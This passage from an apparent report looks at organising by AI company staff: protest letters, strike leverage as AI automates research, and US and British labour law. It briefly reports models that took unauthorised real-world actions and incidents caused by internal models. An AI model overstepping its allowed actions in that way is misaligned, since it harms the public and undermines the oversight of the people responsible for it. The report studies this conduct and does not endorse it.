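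OpenAI's directors barely explained their decision to fire Altman, and the interim chief executive they appointed said that they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Many of the 90% of staff who signed the letter may have thought that keeping the company intact under Altman was safer than letting it collapse, so it would be unfair to treat their signatures as a vote against safety. But they complained in the letter that the directors had said destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". A board whose first duty is to humanity has to be able to say that, because closing a company might be the right decision if its products became dangerous enough.

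The staff also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without Altman. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressure to sign.

Conditions for acting together were close to ideal. In the first section's example, a developer who refused alone lost the job. Here Microsoft had offered to hire everyone who left, so staff risked little by signing, even if few colleagues joined them. Several executives also signed, so staff had little reason to fear their own managers. Staff who wanted to stop a dangerous model would probably have neither advantage.

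The staff who had threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal made no comparable threat over the setbacks to safety at OpenAI the following year. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike left. They had led the team working on how to control AI smarter than people, and Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). By September, the chief technology officer and two research leaders were also leaving, and Altman planned to free the company from the nonprofit's control (Fortune, 2024).

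### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter. Lovely reports that they objected to the use of their companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans and for killing people without human oversight. The signatories made up about 0.5% of Google's staff and a few per cent of OpenAI's, which numbered a few thousand by then.

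The April letter from more than 600 Google employees, about 0.3% of the workforce, went further. It asked Pichai to "reject any classified workloads", as quoted in IPS Journal, and argued that this was the only way to be sure of avoiding harm. The demand was sensible, since a company that can't see what happens on a classified network can't check whether the customer is keeping a promise. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

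OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several others also made deals with the Pentagon. The companies offered assurances about how the Pentagon would use their models, but Lovely thinks the guardrails would be easy to get around. The deals are less than a year old, so they could still change.

Amazon's staff had tried something similar in November 2025, when more than 1,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to promise that its AI would not serve violence, surveillance or mass deportation. They also wanted clean energy for data centres and a say in how Amazon uses AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). The signatories, who stayed anonymous, ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to IT technicians and made up less than 0.1% of Amazon's 1.53 million workers. Amazon defended its climate record, and within six months it had joined the companies supplying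 AI for classified military work.

Anthropic was the exception, but its chief executive had refused the Pentagon's terms himself. The staff had more influence afterwards, when, Curi reports, researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal. They could make it harder for executives to retreat from a position they had already taken in public, which is easier than changing the executives' minds.

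Sympathy from senior people was not enough at Google. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, wrote publicly during the dispute that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution. But according to Lovely, he has not publicly criticized the deal that followed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that staff of rival companies published in July 2026, had far more support from management. It asks the American government to back "an international effort" to create the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does the research needed to build its successors. It argues that the world may need "the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

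Dario Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading AI company among the statement's most prominent signatories. Other senior signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and four more of Anthropic's co-founders. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day and more than 1,300 by September. The share of the workforce that signed is hard to work out because Google and Meta employ huge numbers of people who have nothing to do with training models.

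The request was mild and did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Some signatories wanted more than it asked for. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

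The signatories have won little from Washington so far. In late September executives of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The pledge is not an international effort to control the pace of AI research. The statement may have contributed to it, but that summer's security failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, would have put pressure on the companies and the White House even without the statement.

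The same problem makes it hard to credit staff with the pauses in training that OpenAI and Anthropic began around then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, says the companies acted partly in response to growing concern, including the July statement. But they were also investigating models that had taken unauthorised actions in the real world. OpenAI said it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the statement.

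### Autumn 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after spending three years training models there and at OpenAI. He urged other researchers to ask themselves whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", but he made no formal demand of either company.

Evan Hubinger, one of the two colleagues who backed him, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

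If Marks is right that more senior people worry more, the sceptics have a point, because a union would shift power towards people who worry less. But he was giving his impression of the industry, and concern doesn't always lead to caution. The people he describes as most worried are also the ones who decide to keep building, which he attributes to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

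OpenAI's staff had a more concrete success. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It backs candidates friendly to the AI industry and had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June, Brockman told them on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" about the distraction, according to Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

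Lovely (2026) credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. They probably deserve much of the credit, since Brockman addressed his message to them and mentioned their discomfort. But the second payment was already late by then, and he had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, so he may have been looking for a way out.

The money the Brockmans withheld mattered more to OpenAI's reputation than to Leading the Future, which also received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC that favours regulation, which is less than 1% of the sum the Brockmans withheld.

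It is harder to tell how much staff influenced OpenAI's support for the Illinois and California bills. OpenAI backed the California bill only at the last minute. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. If other investors agree, staff may influence policy without organising a campaign.

On 1 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). At least two of them worked on safety and alignment, and all three had been posting about the dangers of AI. Three weeks earlier, one had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it let him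 say so.

OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed the breach (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Nothing public shows that the company was punishing the three researchers for their opinions, and many other employees who said similar things kept their jobs. But outside evaluators are among the people a worried researcher would most want to talk to. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, others may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a fault, especially if they are unsure which information counts as sensitive.

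By late November the worry had spread to unreleased models. Some employees told Mills that researchers might still find a way to control the strongest ones, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the company. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

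Both companies replied that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it had held up a recent model's training to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good objection to withholding models from the public, since the models that caused that summer's incidents were internal too.

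Mills describes an argument among colleagues, though, not a campaign. Nobody has published a count of the worried employees, and they have made no joint demand of their companies.

### What surveys of researchers show

The best large surveys cover people who publish AI research, not the staff of the leading companies. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, the same as in the 2022 survey. About 70% wanted AI safety research to get more priority, but respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

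A union of these researchers could easily pass a motion for more safety research, but a motion to slow down AI development might well fail. The headline figure on extinction also understates how much they worried about people misusing AI. In the survey, 86% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

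For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 and asked more directly about military work. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, such as logistics. This fits the demands of 2026 fairly well, since Google and OpenAI staff objected in their joint letter to particular uses and not to the armed forces as such.

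Both surveys came before the break-in at Hugging Face and before AI began to do much of the work of AI research. Staff at the companies have probably become more concerned since then.

### Which demands succeeded

The outcomes depended much more on where executives stood than on how many people signed.

| Campaign | Share of staff | Position of executives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 5% of Google | Divided | Google let the contract lapse, and Palantir took over |
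| Altman's return, 2023 | Over 90% of OpenAI | Mostly in favour, against the board | Full success within five days |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | About 0.03% of Google lost their jobs | Opposed | The contract continued |
| Amazon letter, 2025 | Under 0.1% | Opposed | Amazon joined the Pentagon deals |
| Pentagon letters, 2026 | About 0.5% and 0.3% of Google | Opposed at Google and OpenAI | Both companies signed with the Pentagon |
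| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Unknown | Several signed | Two companies endorsed it, with little action from the government |
| Brockman donation, 2026 | Unknown | The company distanced itself from the group | Brockman dropped the second $25 million |

Maven is the clearest case of staff changing a decision that managers wanted to keep. Executives in Google's cloud business had fought for the contract, but the staff had some powerful allies in DeepMind's founders, who had long opposed military use of their technology. A far larger share of the company also signed than in the failed campaigns, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

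Executives may also agree with a demand because they know staff care about it. OpenAI might not have endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" if hundreds of its researchers had been indifferent. Saying that staff win only when executives agree would then understate their influence, because staff helped bring about some of that agreement. The Brockman donation looks like an example.

The successful campaigns also cost the companies little. Google gave up a small contract in 2018, Brockman kept $25 million of his own money, and endorsing a statement costs a company nothing. No campaign has yet made a company abandon or seriously delay a major model against its executives' wishes. Belfield was cautiously optimistic when the Maven campaign was the obvious example, but his optimism looks less justified after the failures of 2024 and 2026. He did warn that the researchers' commitment to acting together might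 not last.

This record gives only limited support to the fear that unelected staff will dictate to governments. The Pentagon lost one supplier in 2018 because of staff pressure but soon found another, and staff letters in 2026 did not stop any deals. If anything, Anthropic's executives have caused the government more trouble than any company's staff.

### Weapons and extinction

Staff have been more willing to oppose their employers over military use than over catastrophic risk. In each of the campaigns over Maven, Nimbus and the Pentagon's use of AI, staff asked a company to give up something it wanted. In the largest joint action on catastrophic risk, staff asked the government for help, with the companies' approval. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter made demands of AI companies, but only 13 people signed it.

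The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the military protests took place at Google and Amazon, where most employees have little to do with training advanced models. A salesperson there can object to a weapons contract without having a view on superintelligence. At Anthropic and OpenAI, where more people work on the most capable models, catastrophic risk has been the main subject of dissent since the summer of 2026.

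Military contracts are also easier to organise against because each has a name, a customer and a signing date. Colleagues who agree that losing control of AI is a serious danger may still disagree about which model to stop. Some also think their own company is the safest one to have in the lead, whereas people tend not to think this way about weapons contracts.

AI staff may therefore feel more strongly than their campaigns suggest. Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their employer's product might kill everyone, a far harsher criticism than the Maven letter made of Google. They spoke as individuals and kept working there. Unreleased models could give people like them something more specific to oppose, because a researcher who thinks a particular model is too dangerous can ask the company to shut it down and ask colleagues to sign the request.

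## How hard AI staff are to replace, and for how long

AI staff have mostly pressed their demands through letters, which rarely move executives determined to resist. A strike would test how much the company needs the people who sign them. Their leverage would depend on how many others can do the work, how long it takes to replace the strikers, how much each week without them costs the company, and how much each striker gives up. A hundred people who would take six months to replace may have more leverage than ten thousand the company can replace in a fortnight.

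### A few hundred researchers and thousands of engineers

Perhaps a few hundred people in the world have directed the training of a leading AI model. They learned what goes wrong at that scale from experiments that only a handful of companies can afford, so universities can't easily produce more of them. Thousands of other engineers at the same companies build apps, maintain software and help customers. Many are very good, but plenty of people elsewhere could do their jobs.

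Meta treated the two groups very differently in 2025. That summer it offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. In October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division but spared the new team it had recruited at such expense.

Companies also pay to keep researchers away from competitors. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had put some departing British staff on paid leave for up to a year, under clauses that barred them from joining a rival. New recruits can't quickly replace those who leave, because the technology may have changed by the time they have learned the job, as Steinhorn notes.

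Ordinary technology workers have lost much of their bargaining power. Until about 2022, an engineer who disliked a job could find another within weeks. JS Tan told Jacobin that rising interest rates then made employers less generous, and that many also used layoffs to weaken staff activism, cutting diversity staff, content moderators and AI ethics teams. His co-author Clarissa Redwine says organising was perhaps at its lowest in 2024 and early 2025, before worries about AI revived it. By August 2026, the year's layoffs had already exceeded 2025's, according to the notes for *How Mass Layoffs Changed Working in Tech* (2026), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us featuring Tan and Redwine.

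A union at an AI company would need the engineers, who have most of the votes, as well as the top researchers, who have most of the leverage. But the researchers need a union least because they can bargain individually.

### What a week without them costs the company

The evidence is mixed on Sofia Liguori's point that AI systems need constant maintenance. Software often keeps running when the people who wrote it stop work, as the New York Times Tech Guild found when its well-organised strike on Election Day failed to disrupt the newspaper. Even training a large model needs less human attention than one might expect. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, but automated tools dealt with nearly all of them and only three required significant human intervention.

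A strike by researchers would do more harm by delaying the next model. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to figures in Willison's *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026). A strike that delayed similar growth by a week would cost the company about $2 billion in sales over the following year. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the growth came from models that customers already had.

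Progress also depends on computing power, which a strike would not take away. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate implies a figure closer to 40. If the same relationship holds in reverse, halving every researcher's speed would slow progress by about a quarter on the first estimate and an eighth on the second. A strike could slow progress more than this if it removed the only people who understood some essential part of the work.

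### How much of the research AI already does

In June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported that the share had passed 90% by September. These figures don't measure who decided what to build.

Anthropic's estimate for research and development as a whole is much lower. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of this work in August, up from below 1% in February, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and people still supervised what Claude led. The company published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for AI companies to report such measurements to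 the public.

Google found less change. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concluded that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, according to Decrypt. This is consistent with Anthropic's figures on code, because AI can write nearly every line of a change that a person directs. In a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is better evidence than an interview of how large the effect was by October.

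The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help explained roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

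METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, according to a summary by Globaia. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If AI makes a researcher twice as productive but can't work without them, the company loses twice as much output when that researcher stops working, which strengthens the researcher's bargaining position.

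### Unvested shares and work visas

Most AI staff have more to fear from losing their jobs than from a month without pay. In the earlier example, someone with $4 million of shares stood to lose $3 million if dismissed after a year. A month's strike would cost them about $83,000 in shares if vesting paused, so even a 5% chance of dismissal, an expected loss of $150,000, would outweigh it.

The faster a company's valuation rises, the more its staff could lose in unvested shares if they quit or are fired. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Ignoring dilution, unvested shares worth $1 million in March were worth about $3 million six months later.

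Vested shares have the opposite effect, at least if the company lets staff sell them. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to strike, so long-serving researchers are the obvious people to strike first. Competition for recruits has also helped newer staff a little. The Wall Street Journal reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares, partly so that they could take risks without fearing an early dismissal.

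AI staff on work visas need protection from dismissal even more than they need a strike fund, because money can't replace a visa sponsor. Neither the United States nor Britain cancels a visa simply because its holder joins a lawful strike, but a striker who is dismissed or replaced has to find a new sponsor quickly. In the United States, losing a job can also set back an application for permanent residence, for which people born in India or China may already have waited years.

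### A month's strike by fifty people

Suppose 50 researchers together do work worth £200 million a month to their company. If they strike for a month, each gives up £100,000 in pay and shares, or £5 million in total. American law often lets employers replace strikers permanently, but a month is too short to find people this specialised. The company can only borrow staff from other teams, who manage a tenth of the normal work, so it loses £180 million worth of work.

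Now suppose AI does half of the team's work. If it can continue without the strikers, that half still gets done during the strike. The borrowed staff still do a tenth of the work, so the company loses only 40% of the month's work.

But the AI may need people to choose its tasks and check its results. The borrowed staff can do a fifth of the human half of the work. If they can also direct only a fifth of the AI's half, 20% of the total work gets done.

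| | Work that continues | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | £180 million |
| AI does half the work and can carry on alone | 60% | £80 million |
| AI does half the work but needs direction | 20% | £160 million |

The strikers want the company to delay its next release by two weeks so that outsiders can test it. The delay would cost about £100 million, or half a month's work. Today the company would do better to agree than to sit through the strike. This would still be true if the AI needed direction, but not if it could carry on alone.

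METR's estimate suggests that AI could also double what the team achieves in a month. The company's losses in the last two rows would then double to £160 million and £320 million. But a two-week delay would also cost twice as much, so the company would make the same decision. Staff would gain leverage only over demands whose cost stayed fixed, such as dropping a particular contract or publishing test results.

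### Is leverage at its peak?

Lovely's claim that AI workers' power is near its peak assumes that companies will eventually be able to replace those workers with computer chips. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies start claiming that AI can replace researchers too.

AI staff could soon become easier to replace. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But his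 forecast extends a trend of only a few months, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first.

Forecasts like these rely on public evidence, which CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. AI staff can see more than the public, so they may be the first to know when their leverage is about to fall. Managers will know too, and have good reason to put off negotiations until it has fallen.

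Some people may become harder to replace for a while. The Next Web reported that human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June because Claude was producing so much code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding adds little if other work is holding a project back, though some of his colleagues disagree. For example, someone who spends half the week coding can at most double their output, even if AI makes the coding instantaneous. The people who do the non-coding work then become more valuable.

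This is a good reply for now, but may not be for long. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, it matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Companies under pressure might also decide to supervise their AI less.

Even if supervisors become harder to replace, a union might not benefit. There will be fewer of them, and many will be managers whom a bargaining unit could exclude. A company can also buy off ten people far more cheaply than five hundred. And a strike by supervisors could be dangerous if the company kept its AI agents running without them. The union would have to insist that the agents stop, or keep enough people at work to watch them, as striking doctors keep enough staff for emergencies.

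Most engineers' leverage has therefore probably peaked. The top researchers' leverage may not have, because they still have to direct the AI and each week of their work is worth more than it was a year ago. But once AI can work without that direction, their leverage could disappear within months, which is less time than DeepMind's staff have spent trying to get a ballot.

### Gains that could outlast the leverage

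New York's newspaper printers faced a similar problem in 1974, when computers were about to make typesetters unnecessary. Their union let the newspapers automate in return for lifetime job guarantees. The printers kept their jobs because they bargained while the papers still needed them. But the deal protected only the printers, whereas AI staff would have to use their leverage to protect other people.

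AI staff would also need someone else to enforce what they won. A promise that only a strike can enforce becomes worthless once strikes no longer hurt the company. A board seat elected by staff would also become worthless if automation left only 20 people to vote, so it would be safer to have an outside body fill it.

Access for outside evaluators is a more promising demand. Anthropic already plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Staff could press the company to guarantee this access in contracts that the evaluators could enforce in court and that strictly limit what the company may redact. The evaluators could then keep reporting even if the company no longer needed the staff who had won them access.

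Staff could also use their influence to get a law passed that requires a licensed person to approve each powerful model. This would preserve some human leverage however good AI became at research, because the company would still need that person's signature. The person signing would need enough time and information to refuse, and staff who now know how long a proper check takes could help write those requirements into the law.

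## What the law lets organised AI staff do

A company facing a strike that would cost it £180 million could give in to its researchers or, if the law allows, dismiss them. In the United States and Britain, whether the law allows it depends largely on what the strike is about. Labour law in both countries grew out of disputes over pay and working conditions, and it protects staff much less if they want to change what their employer makes.

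### Who American labour law covers

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to form a union, bargain and strike. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, runs union elections and can order a company to rehire someone it fired for using these rights.

The Act doesn't protect supervisors, whom Congress excluded in 1947 so that employers could count on their loyalty. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other employees, whatever their job title. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), a case about nurses, the Board held that spending 10–15% of working time on such tasks could make someone a supervisor. An AI researcher who spends half a day a week deciding what junior colleagues will do could therefore fall outside the Act.

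People who shape company policy have no protection either, even if they supervise nobody. The Act doesn't mention them, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) that Congress meant to exclude managerial employees, who "formulate and effectuate management policies". In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Court put the university's professors in this group because they controlled what it taught and how it graded students. The Court compared them to people in industry who decide "the product to be produced".

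Under *Yeshiva*, AI staff who gain a say over safety risk losing their union's right to bargain for them. If a union won its members a binding vote on each release, they would be helping to decide what the company sells. The company could then argue that they had become managers and stop dealing with the union. Leaving the binding decision to outsiders, with staff advising them, would be safer. The risk is lower for most researchers, because the Court said that professionals who use their judgement only within the projects they are given remain employees, including engineers who lead project teams.

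In the United States, supervisors and managers may join a union, but their company can dismiss them for it. That could deprive a union of some of its best-informed members, because several of the Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September lead teams.

### What an American employer must discuss

An employer whose staff have chosen a union must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The two sides may discuss other subjects, but under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) neither can make an agreement conditional on them. A union that strikes to force the employer to accept one of these optional subjects breaks its duty to bargain in good faith.

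Under *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), employers usually don't have to bargain over business strategy. The company cleaned nursing homes and had a dispute with one in Brooklyn over its fee. It ended the contract and dismissed its 35 employees there without first discussing the decision with their union. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on staff, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. When an employer makes a decision like this for economic reasons, it has to bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The Court saw even less reason to require bargaining over "product type and design", which affects jobs only indirectly.

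Decisions about which model to train and when to release it look very much like decisions about product type and design. An American union could therefore make a company discuss dismissals or testers' workloads, but not the score a model must reach before launch. The right to refuse projects on ethical grounds is harder to classify. It limits the grounds for discipline, which an employer must normally discuss, but the company would argue that staff could use it to veto individual products.

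### Protests about the product

American employees have some protection even without a union, because the Act covers any joint action for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven non-union workers walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore. The company fired them, and the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate them.

A protest about a product is harder to tie to the staff's own interests as employees. *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) helps a little. Workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage and urged readers to write to their legislators. The Supreme Court held that the Act protected this, since employees can improve their conditions through politics as well as by dealing with their employer. But it warned that some causes would be too remote from employees' interests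 to be protected.

A complaint about other people's safety can be too remote from employees' own working conditions for the Act to protect it. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline because their nursing home was dangerously hot for its residents. The Board held that the Act didn't protect them because their concern was for the residents, not their own working conditions. If they had complained that it was too hot to work, they would probably have won. An AI tester who warns that a model endangers the public is in much the same position and may have to rely on whistleblower law.

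Staff can even lose legal protection by criticising their employer's product. During a contract dispute in 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes, without mentioning the dispute. The station dismissed them for disloyalty, and the Supreme Court sided with the station in the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953). AI staff who criticise a model in public are therefore safer if they also explain how the model affects their own work.

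Technology workers have had mixed results. Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa in 2020 after they criticised its climate policy and supported warehouse workers who were worried about Covid. The Board's Seattle office concluded that the dismissals were unlawful, and Amazon settled in 2021, agreeing to give both women back pay. Their support for the warehouse workers was clearly linked to working conditions. The link was less obvious for three former Google employees who had protested against the company's work for the American border agency. The Board's prosecutors took up their case in 2021, which suggests that opposing a customer contract on ethical grounds might also be protected. But the prosecutors' view is not a ruling, and those under the next administration may disagree.

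Even staff with a strong case can wait years. SpaceX dismissed eight employees after a 2022 open letter criticising Elon Musk. Prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint in January 2024, but SpaceX challenged the Board's constitutionality and persuaded a court to halt the case. If AI staff had been dismissed in 2022 for objecting to a model, that model would have been obsolete before their case was resolved.

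### Strikes and replacements

An American employer can't dismiss people for a lawful strike over pay, but it can permanently replace them. The Supreme Court said so in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), after the company replaced striking telegraph operators in San Francisco with operators from other cities. Strikers must get the chance to return when a suitable job opens, but they may wait years if their replacements stay.

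The *Mackay* rule doesn't apply if staff are striking against an unfair labour practice, such as the dismissal of their organisers. Those strikers are entitled to their jobs back, even if the company has to let their replacements go. An AI company that dismissed a few organisers would therefore risk provoking a strike in which it couldn't keep the replacements. In other strikes, *Mackay* is a bigger threat to ordinary engineers than to top researchers.

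The secret "research strike" that some DeepMind staff have discussed would have no legal protection in the United States, because the law does not protect staff who stay at work on full pay and deliberately do less. The company could dismiss them. In Britain, a union would have to hold a ballot before organising a slowdown, so the slowdown would be difficult to keep secret. The employer could also refuse to pay people who did only part of their job.

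American law separately protects people who stop work in good faith because conditions at their workplace are "abnormally dangerous". In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger. A forecast that a future model could kill everyone, including the staff, probably wouldn't satisfy a judge.

### Pay, hours and trade disputes in Britain

British law has no general ban on supervisors in a bargaining unit, so a union that wants to bargain for DeepMind's research leads can at least ask to include them. At Apple's shop in Cambridge, the CWU chose to leave managers out. The Central Arbitration Committee's decision records the union's proposed unit as "All permanent staff, excluding Managers".

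Compulsory recognition, however, requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. That is narrower than the American list, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is relying on this limit in London.

The law on strikes is separate and somewhat broader. Strikers usually break their employment contracts, so a union that organises a strike needs immunity from being sued. It has this immunity only in a trade dispute, which is a dispute between workers and their own employer wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or who does which work. Without a trade dispute, the company can ask a court to stop the strike, and the strikers lose their special protection from dismissal.

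The most useful precedent for AI staff is *BBC v. Hearn*. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term saying that staff need not take part in broadcasts to South Africa.

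The DeepMind staff's demand for a right of moral refusal looks a lot like Lord Denning's suggestion. But in a later House of Lords case, *Universe Tankships* (1983), Lord Cross said that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer put it into the contract. In *P v. NASUWT* (2003), however, the House of Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they were objecting to what their employer required them to do.

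A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract would therefore probably be unlawful. A strike for the right to decline military work would have a reasonable chance of being lawful, if the staff really wanted that right. The organisers' public campaign could weaken their case, because the more they say they aim to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using Google's AI, the more easily Google can argue that the demand for a right to decline is a pretext.

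British workers also can't lawfully strike in support of people at another company. Staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could strike in Britain on the same day only if each group had its own trade dispute and its own ballot. Morning Star's *Employment Rights Act does not go far enough, Miners' Gala hears* (2026) reports that in July Gawain Little of the General Federation of Trade Unions called for the return of solidarity action and the right to strike over "political issues", neither of which the Employment Rights Act 2025 restored.

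### Strike ballots under the Employment Rights Act

The Act did make lawful strikes easier to organise. A union still has to ballot the members it will call on to strike and win a majority of the votes. But since 18 February 2026 it has had to give the employer only 10 days' notice instead of 14, and a successful ballot lasts for 12 months instead of six, according to Chambers' *Employment Rights Act 2025 industrial action guide for employers*. The longer mandate suits AI staff, who could win a ballot in January and wait to strike until the company schedules a release.

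The Act also extended strikers' protection from dismissal, which in many cases used to end after 12 weeks (Designing Buildings, *The Employment Rights Act; current and future changes*). New regulations against milder punishments, such as denying strikers a promotion, were due to take effect on 30 October, according to Brightmine's *Reform of trade union laws*.

The remaining hurdle is that at least half of the members entitled to vote must do so. The TUC, the federation of British unions, says that the Act introduced electronic and workplace voting from August 2026, and that the government is due to scrap the turnout rule but hasn't yet. *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule* (Mahmood, 2026) reported on 4 December that the heads of Unite and Unison were still asking for the rule's removal.

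Under this rule, opponents of a strike can do better by not voting. Suppose a union has 1,000 members at an AI company. If 499 vote to strike and nobody votes against, the ballot fails because turnout is below half. If 251 vote for and 249 against, it succeeds. In *Ballot results December 2026* (2026), the civil servants' union PCS reported that 357 of its 634 members at Acas, the conciliation service, had voted, a turnout of 56%, and that 262 of them backed a strike.

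### The right of access and Prospect's deal with Google

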